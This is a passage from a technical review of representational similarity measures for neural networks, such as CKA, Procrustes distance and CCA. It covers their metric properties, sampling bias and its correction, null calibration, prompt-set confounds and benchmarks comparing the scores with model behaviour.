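The recipe also works with angles in place of straight-line distances. For CKA no alignment is necessary, and taking the arccosine gives a distance called angular CKA. The *Supplementary Information* to the paper by Williams and colleagues proves that angles obey the triangle inequality. For three tables 1, 2 and 3, each scaled to a norm of 1,

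cos θ₁₃ = cos θ₁₂ cos θ₂₃ + c sin θ₁₂ sin θ₂₃

where c is the cosine between the parts of tables 1 and 3 that are perpendicular to table 2. Since c is at least −1, the right-hand side is at least cos(θ₁₂ + θ₂₃), so θ₁₃ is at most θ₁₂ + θ₂₃.

Taking the arccosine turns a score into a true distance only if the score is a cosine between points in one common space. It doesn't work for the CCA scores in the table, because the angles would be 0, 0 and 90 degrees, which violate the triangle inequality. Padding and whitening the models as the recipe requires gives angles of 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy it.

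The arccosine also doesn't make CKA more sensitive, because it never changes which of two pairs is more similar. Models A and B, which differ in whether they contain the harm pattern, have a CKA of 0.988. The difference between them looks bigger as an angle (9 degrees, a tenth of the maximum) than as 1 − 0.988 = 0.012.

### Mapping many networks

Williams and colleagues used a true distance to map 2,000 of the 423,624 architectures in NAS-Bench-101, a database of image classifiers. They computed the distance between every pair, then looked for a way to place the architectures as points in ordinary flat space while preserving these distances. With about 20 dimensions, 95% of the distances were within roughly 10% of their original values. Two dimensions, the usual choice for a plot, distorted the distances badly.

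Each network then had a short list of coordinates, which predicted its accuracy on test images. The predictions were moderately good even from the first layer, which has the same design in every network and so differs only through training. The same method, applied to the brain regions, predicted each region's place in the anatomical hierarchy.

In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, adding more random noise to the training images each time. Under an angular Procrustes distance, the copies formed an orderly path from least to most noise. This order disappeared when they left out the rotation step. A regression on the aligned representations could also predict how much noise a held-out copy had received in training.

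The coordinates in such maps are usually approximate, for the same reason that no flat map of the Earth preserves every distance. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study a distance that avoids this problem. It is the straight-line distance between two models' centred tables of prompt similarities, so any collection of models fits exactly into flat space. The drawback is that it responds to the overall scale of the activations, because it omits CKA's division by the tables' norms. Dividing each table by its norm removes that sensitivity and gives the chord distance, which also allows an exact fit.

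Estimates can violate the triangle inequality even when the true distances obey it. Xiong and colleagues correct their estimates for the bias from sampling a limited number of prompts and neurons, but the corrected squared distances can be inconsistent or even negative. They fix this by collecting the estimated dot products between all the models' tables in one matrix and replacing its negative eigenvalues with zero. The repaired matrix is never further from the true one than the original estimate was, although its entries are slightly biased.

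### Paths through layers and checkpoints

The axioms alone don't make a distance informative. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, give the example of a measure that is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others. It satisfies all three axioms but can't distinguish a small change from a large one. They therefore add a fourth condition, rectifiability, which requires the distance between two points to equal the length of the shortest path between them. Angular CKA meets this condition. If every point on the path must be a table with a norm of 1, the chord distance does not meet it, because those tables lie on a sphere and the chord cuts straight through it.

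Lange and colleagues used angular CKA to treat the layers of an image classifier as points on a path from the pixels to the correct labels. Successive steps were nearly perpendicular, and training did not straighten the path. For every 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) that a block of layers moved towards the labels, it moved about 0.3 radians sideways. One explanation they consider is that these distances do not reflect how hard a transformation is to compute.

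The same approach works for checkpoints. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) divides the total length of a training path by the distance between its two ends. The triangle inequality guarantees that this ratio, the tortuosity, is at least 1. With 1 − CKA, the path from T through M to H would have a meaningless ratio of 0.59.

Krishnagopal's distance compares covariances between neurons instead of similarities between prompts, so it also detects rotations between checkpoints. Tortuosity averaged 1.01 when the correct label depended on the sign of one input and 4.18 when it depended on the signs of four, although training stopped at the same accuracy in both cases. In 30 further runs, networks that had taken less direct paths drifted more when training continued, even after controlling for the number of relevant inputs. The distance between the first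 and last checkpoints did not predict this drift. The networks were small, so the result may not extend to language models. Path length also depends on how often the analyst saves checkpoints, because skipping checkpoints can only shorten the measured path.

Barwell and colleagues tested for additivity along a gradient, which was already a criterion in Wilson and Shmida's *Measuring beta diversity with presence-absence data* (1984). Additivity is a stronger requirement than the triangle inequality, because the distances between successive points must add up exactly to the distance between the endpoints. The angle is additive for T, M and H, because M lies on the shortest path between T and H, but the chord distance is not.

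Additivity conflicts with requiring a measure to have a fixed maximum. If a model changes from representing only topic to only harm, and then to only question form, each step is 90 degrees. The first and last versions are also 90 degrees apart, not 180, because models 90 degrees apart already share nothing. Similarly, no measure with a fixed maximum can be additive along an ecological gradient where the species are completely replaced more than once.

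### Why some comparisons need no distance

Legendre and De Cáceres class the Euclidean property (P13) as useful only for special applications, and ecologists still use Bray–Curtis dissimilarity although it violates the triangle inequality. For example, if one site has a single individual of species 1, a second has one individual each of species 1 and 2, and a third has a single individual of species 2, the dissimilarity is 1/3 between the first and second sites and 1/3 between the second and third. Between the first and third it is 1, which is more than the sum of 2/3. Ecologists who want to place sites on a map take the square root first, which raises each 1/3 to 0.577 and removes the violation. Like the arccosine for CKA, the square root is applied when the analysis calls for it.

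The axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting change. In Legendre's insecticide study, Bray–Curtis detected a change that Euclidean distance missed, although Euclidean distance satisfies every axiom and Bray–Curtis can violate the triangle inequality. The study compared each ditch with its own earlier state, so it did not rely on the triangle inequality.

Symmetry can be a disadvantage too. If model A loses its harm neuron, linear regression shows that information was lost, because the original predicts the new version perfectly but not the reverse. CKA gives the same score in either order, so it can't show whether the model lost the neuron or gained it. Williams warns in The Transmitter against treating prediction and geometric similarity as answers to the same question, since a network may predict a brain recording well even when the recording doesn't predict the network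 well.

Several recent measures keep the direction of a comparison:

- *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses cycle-kNN. For each input, it finds the nearest neighbours in one model, then finds those neighbours' own neighbours in the other model, and checks whether the original input is among them. The score can change when the models swap roles.
- *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) uses information imbalance, which tests whether nearest neighbours in one representation are also close in another. A value near 0 in one direction and near 1 in the other indicates that one representation contains the other.

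*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) starts with a directed score equivalent to R² and takes the lower of the two directions, so two representations don't count as highly similar just because one contains the other. The resulting score is symmetric, but subtracting it from 1 gives a measure that can violate the triangle inequality. For three one-neuron models whose patterns lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, this measure is 0.25 between neighboring models and 0.75 between the first and third, which is more than the 0.5 total of the two smaller steps.

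### Which uses require the axioms

| Use | Triangle inequality | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking pairs by similarity | not needed | optional |
| Comparing a model with one fixed reference | not needed | hides whether information was lost or gained |
| Clustering or mapping many models | needed for reliable results | needed |
| Measuring a path or adding up successive changes | essential | optional |
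| Testing whether one model retains another's information | not needed | unsuitable |

Some researchers use a true distance without relying on the axioms. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which measures how far training runs diverge, reports angular CKA because it rises with dissimilarity, like the paper's other measurements. Path lengths do not require symmetry, because training has a direction. Lange and colleagues note that mathematicians have extended the geometry of paths to asymmetric distances.

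The triangle inequality matters most to an overseer who checks each update of a model only against the previous checkpoint. Suppose a model goes from representing only topic to representing only harm in 90 updates of 1 degree each. Each update scores 0.00015 on 1 − CKA, and the scores add up to only 0.014, although the final model shares nothing with the original. The angles add up to 90 degrees. With a true distance, such as the angle, the total change can't exceed the sum of the steps, so a small sum guarantees a small total change. An overseer who also compares every checkpoint directly with the original can use either score.

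## How far does a score depend on the number and choice of prompts?

The proofs about invariance and distance hold for any fixed set of prompts. But analysts usually want to draw conclusions about prompts they did not run, and a different set would give a different score. The ecologists' list includes a correction for undersampling. The standard formulas for CKA, Procrustes distance and CCA lack this correction, and the resulting error can make unrelated models look almost identical.

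### Why unrelated models can score close to 1

Suppose the activations of two models are independent random numbers. Each diagonal entry of the table K = XXᵀ is a sum of p squared activations, so it grows in proportion to p, the number of neurons. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of positive and negative products that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only about √p. When neurons far outnumber prompts, the diagonal dominates both models' tables and the cosine between them approaches 1, even though the tables have little in common except that each prompt is similar to itself.

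Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for this chance score that Age Smilde and colleagues published in 2008. For n prompts and models with p₁ and p₂ neurons, it simplifies to

chance CKA ≈ √( p₁/(p₁ + n + 1) × p₂/(p₂ + n + 1) )

The table gives the result for two unrelated models of equal width.

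| Prompts | 100 neurons | 1,000 neurons | 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

These values apply when every neuron varies independently. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which reduces the bias. For normally distributed activations, the same calculation works with the participation ratio in place of the number of neurons. A layer with 4,096 neurons but a participation ratio of 50 would have a chance score of about 0.05 on 1,000 prompts, rather than 0.80.

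The bias matters most when an analyst compares scores from representations of different sizes. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with fMRI brain scans of people looking at 720 images. On average, the scans covered 997 voxels (small volumes of brain) in the primary visual cortex but only 112 in the left fusiform face area. If the scans were pure noise, the formula would give the visual cortex about twice the score of the face area. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled the scans, so that they no longer matched the images shown to the classifiers, ordinary CKA fell only slightly.

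### Correcting for limited prompts and neurons

Murphy and colleagues recommend debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues included in an updated version of their paper. The analyst sets the diagonal of each table to zero, so that self-similarity no longer counts, and then centres the remaining entries:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)), for i ≠ j

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table. The diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between K̃ and L̃, and it can range from −1 to 1.

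In the brain data, debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled scans and slightly positive for scans in the correct order. It also reproduced the finding from earlier studies that early visual areas match a network's early layers. For MEG, a second type of recording, it showed no similarity, although ordinary CKA gave positive scores.

Debiasing doesn't remove random error, which can be large with few prompts. In the four-prompt example, debiasing changes the CKA between models A and B only from 0.988 to 0.979, but it lowers the CKA between models A and C from 0.012 to −0.66. Scores from four prompts are erratic because each model's table has only two independent entries left after debiasing.

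Neuroscientists also record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain area. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that debiased CKA is still biased in this case. Its numerator compares neurons across two systems, but its denominator compares each system with itself and so includes terms that pair a neuron with itself. These terms inflate the denominator and lower the score, so the paper's correction leaves them out. An analyst who records every neuron in a layer of a language model and wants to know only about that layer doesn't need this second correction.

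Even with both corrections, the estimate is not exactly unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance. Their centered kernel distance, which omits CKA's division by the norms, does have one when squared. If d is the true distance, they show that the variance of this estimate is at most

C(d²ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂

and C is a constant that depends on how extreme the activations can be. The rate at which the error shrinks does not depend on the dimensionality of the inputs, so complex inputs such as natural images need not require exponentially more samples. But Xiong and colleagues did not work out a precise value for C, so the bound can't tell an analyst how many prompts are enough.

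The bound does show when more prompts stop helping. With 4,096 neurons sampled from each system, ε falls from 0.0105 with 100 prompts to 0.0007 with 4,096 prompts. A million prompts would reduce it only to 0.0005. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise using roughly equal numbers of prompts and neurons. In their comparison of ten brain recordings and networks, balanced samples ranked the pairs about as accurately as samples with ten times as many images or ten times as many neurons, but not both.

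A low score can also be accurate, because models may differ as a result of their training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. For a simple linear network with d inputs and m training examples, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations. When signal and noise are equally strong, it is 0.17 at m = d/2, zero at m = d and 0.5 at m = 2d. The correlation is lowest where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training examples exactly, including their noise. Running more prompts through the trained networks would not change these values, because the networks' representations really do differ.

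### Testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis against chance

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. As part of their evidence, they compared vision models given images with language models given the captions. The more capable the language model, the more similar the two representations were.

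More capable models also tend to be larger, and size can raise a similarity score by chance in two ways. Wider layers increase the bias described above. Greater depth also raises the score if the analyst compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reports the best match, as Huh and colleagues did. For two models with 24 and 32 layers, the best match is the highest of 768 scores.

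Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects with a procedure called null calibration:

1. Compute the similarity score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that an image no longer corresponds to its own caption, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times (they used 200 shuffles in their simulations).
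3. Find the threshold τ that separates the top 5% of these scores from the rest.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold τ is 0.1, but only 0.2 if τ is 0.5. To correct for the search over layers, the analyst applies each shuffle to all layers at once, records the best match, and sets τ from the distribution of these best matches. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still left an upward bias in simulations.

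Gröger and colleagues repeated the original analysis on 1,024 images and captions, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. The number of neurons per input ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
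| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the proportion of an input's ten nearest neighbours that both models share. Calibration barely changed it because its chance level is low. For k neighbours among n inputs, that level is k/(n − 1) whatever the width of the models, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which compares distances between nearby inputs, showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

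They say that the trend in CKA "disappears", which is too strong for a correlation of 0.45, but the result shows that much of the original trend came from model size. Xiong and colleagues add that calibration provides a zero point but doesn't correct the bias from sampling inputs and neurons.

Other researchers dispute what the remaining evidence means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA uses all pairs of inputs and compares numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap uses only nearby inputs and compares which ones are related. Because the measures differ in both respects, a difference between their results doesn't show whether convergence is local or whether it concerns relations instead of distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) accordingly treats each alignment claim as a test of one relation at a fixed scale and under a fixed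 protocol.

The number of inputs also affects neighbour overlap. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 image–text pairs towards a million and found that the relationship between overlap and language performance weakened. An input's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024 but only 0.001% of a million, so high overlap in the larger collection requires much finer agreement. The best-supported conclusion is that more capable vision and language models increasingly agree about which inputs are roughly alike.

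### How one prompt or group can determine the score

Even a large sample can give a misleading score if a few prompts produce unusual activations. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copy a centred representation and move a group of its points, S, away from the others in a straight line. If S contains a share ρ of the points, then as the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

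ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

where the means are from the original representation, x stands for the activations of one input, and PR is the participation ratio.

Moving only the first prompt of model A gives a limit of 1/3 × 1 × 1.10 = 0.37. With 10,000 prompts and a participation ratio of 100, moving one prompt of typical size lowers CKA to about 0.001, because the contrast between that prompt and all the others now accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy. For the same reason, if two models both place the same prompt far from the rest, CKA is close to 1 however much they differ on the other prompts. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between later layers of large networks.

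In one experiment, researchers took a ten-class image classifier's activations for 10,000 training images and shifted one class in a direction that kept it separate from the others. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell almost to zero, yet a single linear classifier sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy. In an artificial dataset of two clusters, moving one cluster lowered CKA below 0.2, although the distances within each cluster did not change.

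Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike or different, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They even produced a grid of scores in the shape of a Christmas tree. In the network whose layers they made look more alike, retraining had shifted part of one class away from the other images, as the theory would suggest.

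These shifts are harmless only if the readout ignores the direction of movement. A frozen probe that uses this direction could fail, so a lower score may be a useful warning. Davari and colleagues say such shifts need not occur in many applications, and recommend using several measures instead of abandoning CKA. An analyst can also check for outliers by removing the prompts with the largest activations and recalculating the score.

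### Categories and confounds in the prompt set

An analyst can give the same two models almost any score by choosing the prompts. In the four-prompt example, models A and B have a CKA of 0.988 only because the prompts cover two topics.

Now suppose all four prompts are about chemistry. Two are harmful and two are harmless, and each pair contains one question. The topic neuron has the same value for every prompt, so centring removes it. Model A then varies only with harmfulness and model B only with phrasing, and CKA is 0. If both harmful prompts are questions and both harmless ones are not, the two remaining neurons follow the same pattern and CKA is 1.

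*Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) argues that broad categories dominate many published CKA scores. If X = M + W, where M contains the average activations of each input's category and W contains the deviations from those averages, the table of similarities is

XXᵀ = MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ

When the images cover dogs, cars and furniture, MMᵀ is the largest term, and any competent classifier separates these categories. A high score may therefore show only that both models can do the task. Consistent with this, the models with the highest CKA had the lowest capacity. According to the paper, this is because small models have little room to represent anything beyond the categories.

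Competitors in the Re-Align Challenge, held with the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested this mechanism. One task was to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would disagree as much as possible. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry, which used only dogs and their wild relatives and reached an average CKA of 0.446. A random sample of dog images would give a higher score, because the entrants searched 6,250 candidates for the images on which the models disagreed most. The images still contained categories, since the candidates came from 118 breeds and seven wild species.

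Another task was to choose 20 models that would agree as much as possible on hidden images. *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* reports scores for several choices of models, including these two:

| Images | Mixed architectures | Vision transformers only |
|---|---|---|
| Ten broad classes | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 100 classes | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Hidden evaluation images | 0.68 | 0.70 |

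The mixed set appears far more similar on the ten-class images but slightly less similar on the hidden ones, so the choice of images affected the ranking as well as the scores. The first two rows use only 500 images each, but random error is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.96 to 0.68.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the models' training objective was also a crucial factor in how well a ranking carries over to new data. The relative similarities of self-supervised vision models, which learn without human labels, were among the more consistent across datasets.

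*Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic et al., 2024) shows that confounds like the one between harmfulness and phrasing also affect RSA. Two systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways can receive a high score if the features they use vary together in the images. Adding more images with the same confound does not help. Researchers have to vary the features independently, as in the chemistry example where each pair contained one question.

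### When symmetric inputs make equivalent models look different

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when inputs have a symmetry, such as images of one object at every angle, networks can be equally good at a task but have different tables of similarities.

Their simplest example has two networks, each with four neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred direction, and the preferred directions within a network are 90 degrees apart. They are north, east, south and west in one network, and northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest in the other. A linear readout can recover any direction perfectly from either network.

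Suppose the analyst tests the networks on north, east, south and west. In the first network, each direction activates one neuron, and the similarity between north and east is zero. In the second, each direction activates two neurons, and north and east share one of them, so their similarity is 0.5. CKA between the two networks is 0.82. No rotation of activation space maps one network's activations onto the other's, so CKA's invariance to rotation doesn't bring the score to 1.

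Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. The more the networks' preferred angles differed, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91). The preferred angles had no clear relationship with reconstruction error (a correlation of 0.03).

The effect shrinks quickly when many neurons with broad responses cover the circle. The similarity between two test directions can vary by 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.025 with 16. Wide layers can still show the effect, because training sometimes left only four distinct preferred directions among 15 neurons. The experiments used simple networks and images, so they do not show how often this happens in language models. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the difference is real and may matter for tasks that treat some directions as special.

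### What to report with a score

Using too few prompts can make unrelated models look alike. In ecology, undersampling tends to cause the opposite error, making identical communities look different, because two incomplete surveys of the same forest will record different rare species. Ecologists sometimes account for chance by comparing a result with results from random communities, as the Raup–Crick measure does. Null calibration applies the same idea to models.

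A pattern can be absent from both models' representations because of the choice of prompts, just as water plants are absent from a survey of dry ground. If the prompts include no harmful requests, a pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests cannot appear in either model, and the score depends entirely on other patterns. A high score on such prompts is no evidence that the models treat harmful requests alike.

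A reader therefore needs four pieces of information to interpret a score:

- **Prompt set.** The report should give the number of prompts, their source and the categories they cover. It should also give scores within categories, especially for any category that matters to the conclusion.
- **Estimator.** "CKA" is ambiguous unless the report specifies whether the analyst corrected for limited prompts, limited neurons or both. The number of neurons and the method of choosing layers also belong here.
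- **Null distribution.** The report should explain what the analyst shuffled and whether each shuffle repeated the search over layers. Shuffling only within categories tests for agreement beyond those categories. In the four-prompt example, shuffling model B's prompts within each topic always gives a CKA of 0.988 or 1, so the original score of 0.988 is no evidence that models A and B share anything except topic.
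- **Uncertainty.** For their own distance, Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the prompts and neurons. When the true distance is close to zero, the bootstrap is unreliable and they suggest a permutation test instead. An interval from resampling covers only prompts of the same kind, so an analyst who wants to generalise to other kinds has to test them.

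## Do the measures track differences in what models do?

An analyst who chooses the prompts well and corrects the estimator may still not know whether two models with a score of 0.9 will behave alike. Several groups of researchers have therefore tested the measures by assembling models that differ in some known way, usually in behaviour, and checking whether the scores differ accordingly.

### Sensitivity and specificity

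Ding and colleagues borrowed the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" from statistical testing. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it does not respond to other changes. Projection-weighted CCA responds strongly to the random seed of a BERT model, so it lacks specificity by this standard.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last layer of a BERT model, starting with the weakest, and trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. The probe was right 80% of the time before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the damage as detectable once the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer in a model with a different seed.

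| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

Ding and colleagues then replaced the detection threshold with the rank correlation between dissimilarity and difference in accuracy. These are the Spearman correlations for five of their six language tests:

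| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

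The results favor Procrustes distance more for its consistency than for a clear lead. It came first in only one of the six tests but second in all the others. Its average was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA, and it was level with CKA on image classifiers.

HANS contains sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it relies on shared words. One hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds, performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked this variation, even though the activations came from ordinary sentences. Some of the measures' sensitivity to random seeds, which had looked like a lack of specificity, therefore reflected real differences in behaviour. However, no measure did well on the antonym or numerical tests.

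### Twenty-four measures and no overall winner

*ReSi* extends the comparison to 24 measures and to networks for language, vision and graphs. Two of its six tests compare representations with predictions, using models that differ only in their training seed. In the other four, the researchers create the differences themselves, so they have a reason to expect certain representations to be more alike than others.

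- **Accuracy difference.** Models whose accuracy differs more should have less similar representations.
- **Output difference.** The same should hold for models that disagree more on individual inputs.
- **Label randomisation.** Some models learn from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones.
- **Shortcuts.** An artificial feature in the training data reveals the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance.
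- **Augmentation.** Models train on data with different amounts of artificial variation.
- **Layer order.** Neighbouring layers of a network should be more alike than distant ones.

In the tests of labels, shortcuts and augmentation, models trained the same way should be more similar to each other than to models trained differently.

No measure ranked first in every domain. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs. A version of nearest-neighbour overlap ranked first on vision, although CKA and Procrustes are far better known in that field. Results also varied within a single test. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 at separating image classifiers by their use of shortcuts, but 0.38 at the same task with BERT models.

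The results also depend on how behaviour is defined. For BERT models trained on film reviews, CKA's correlation was −0.06 with differences in accuracy but 0.48 with differences in predicted probabilities. Two models can have equal accuracy and make different mistakes, so accuracy is the cruder standard. Small differences between measures mean little in these two tests, because each correlation uses only 45 pairs drawn from ten models.

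Raw Procrustes distance lacks five properties that the ecologists consider essential, yet it ranked above the normalised version on language and graphs. For BERT models trained with different amounts of label noise, it scored 0.86 and the normalised version scored 0.49. But the models in each of these comparisons share an architecture, so their activations are in comparable units, and the overall size of the activations can carry information about training. The ecologists' requirements matter most when units may differ, which these tests don't examine. Size can also mislead, as in one test on graph networks where the correlation with output differences was −0.18 for raw Procrustes distance and 0.63 for the normalised version.

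*From Layers to Networks* reports better results from combining several layers. The method converts each layer's table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from one input to another, then multiplies the tables for different layers. CKA on the combined tables correlated at 0.43 with accuracy differences between BERT models, compared with 0.35 for the best earlier measure. On Ding and colleagues' antonym test, the correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes distance.

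The new measures weren't always better. Combined CKA scored 0.40 on output differences between BERT models, lower than ordinary CKA, and results on graphs were mixed. The best layers to combine also depended on the test, with widely spaced layers working best for accuracy and the deepest layers for individual outputs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing which layers to combine, which isn't possible with single-layer measures.

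### Agreement with behaviour

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' decisions, including which images they got wrong and which classes they confused. They then calculated how closely each measure of representational similarity matched these similarities in behaviour across pairs of models.

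The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA. Some agreement is expected, because Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA is an average agreement between linear readouts.

The choice of models also affected the ranking, because the 19 included untrained versions of several architectures. *Contravariance Theory* points out that training greatly changes the strength of features, and that CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance retain this change while regression can remove much of it by reweighting the features. Because training also changes behaviour, a collection that mixes trained and untrained models can favour the first three measures even if they are no better at comparing trained models with each other.

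Bo and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Using the same separation score as Wu and colleagues, they found a separation between trained and untrained models of 3.73 under Procrustes distance, but only 0.57 under CCA and 0.55 under regression. Repeating the analysis on trained models alone would show how much of the ranking remains.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of 17 language models, avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself under 20 different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. When the prompts changed a model's representations through more of its depth, as measured by CKA, its answers also varied more. The correlation was 0.76, or 0.65 without the prompts that dictated a format. CKA and Procrustes scores were almost perfectly correlated, so the study gives no reason to prefer either measure.

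Wu and colleagues combined seven measures by treating each measure's scores as a network of links between 35 vision models. They then repeatedly updated each network using the average of the others, which strengthened links that several measures supported. The combined measure scored 12.42 on separating model families, compared with 3.95 for RSA, the best single measure.

This gain needs careful interpretation because the updates draw on each model's nearest neighbours, so they probably tighten any clusters that already exist. The score for two models also depends on the rest of the collection, so proofs about pairs of matrices no longer apply to it. Separating families is also different from tracking behaviour. In the study by Bo and colleagues, no behavioural measure separated architectural families by more than 0.61 on average. The ranking of measures also depends on whether they are judged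 by behaviour or by family separation. Procrustes distance matched behaviour best in that study, but it came behind RSA, CKA and soft matching at separating the model families studied by Wu and colleagues.

### High scores despite important differences

Benchmarks use existing trained networks, which may not include the cases where a measure fails. Cloos and colleagues used optimisation to search for such cases directly. They found that random data adjusted to a CKA near 1 with a brain recording could still lack some of the recording's task information.

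The same was true of linear regression, even with a penalty on large weights and testing on held-out conditions. In other cases, a classifier could decode the experimental variables better from the optimised data than from the original recording. Removing weak components from the recording as possible noise did not explain this. A score can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much task information two datasets share.

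These experiments show that a high score doesn't guarantee that particular information is present, but not how often ordinary training produces high scores without it. Cloos and colleagues also compared trained recurrent networks with two of the recordings. The measures disagreed about which networks were most similar to the brain, and even about whether the networks resembled it more than modified versions of the recordings did.

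In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, deliberately making their internal organisation different. An extra training objective pushed neurons in one group to specialise in particular digits, while neurons in the ordinary group responded to several digits in a graded way. Both groups recognised about 98.5% of digits. The table compares each group with ordinary networks, averaged over 20 seeds.

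| | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The measure in the fourth row treats each neuron as a point, located by its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of points. It shows a large change. In other analyses, the specialised networks used more separate pathways for different digits.

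This result is less surprising because CKA and Procrustes distance are invariant to rotation, so neither can detect a rotation that turns specialised neurons into mixed ones. The experiment did not include soft matching, which might have detected the specialisation.

The evidence that the reorganisation affected behaviour is weaker. The difference in accuracy was significant only when the researchers pooled the three strongest levels of blur. The extra objective also changed the sharpness of the neurons' responses and the connections between them, so the experiment doesn't show that the reorganisation alone caused the loss of robustness. When the researchers made the objective five times stronger, CKA with the ordinary network fell to 0.936 and RSA to 0.897, so the measures are at least somewhat sensitive to this kind of training.

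### When models behave alike for different reasons

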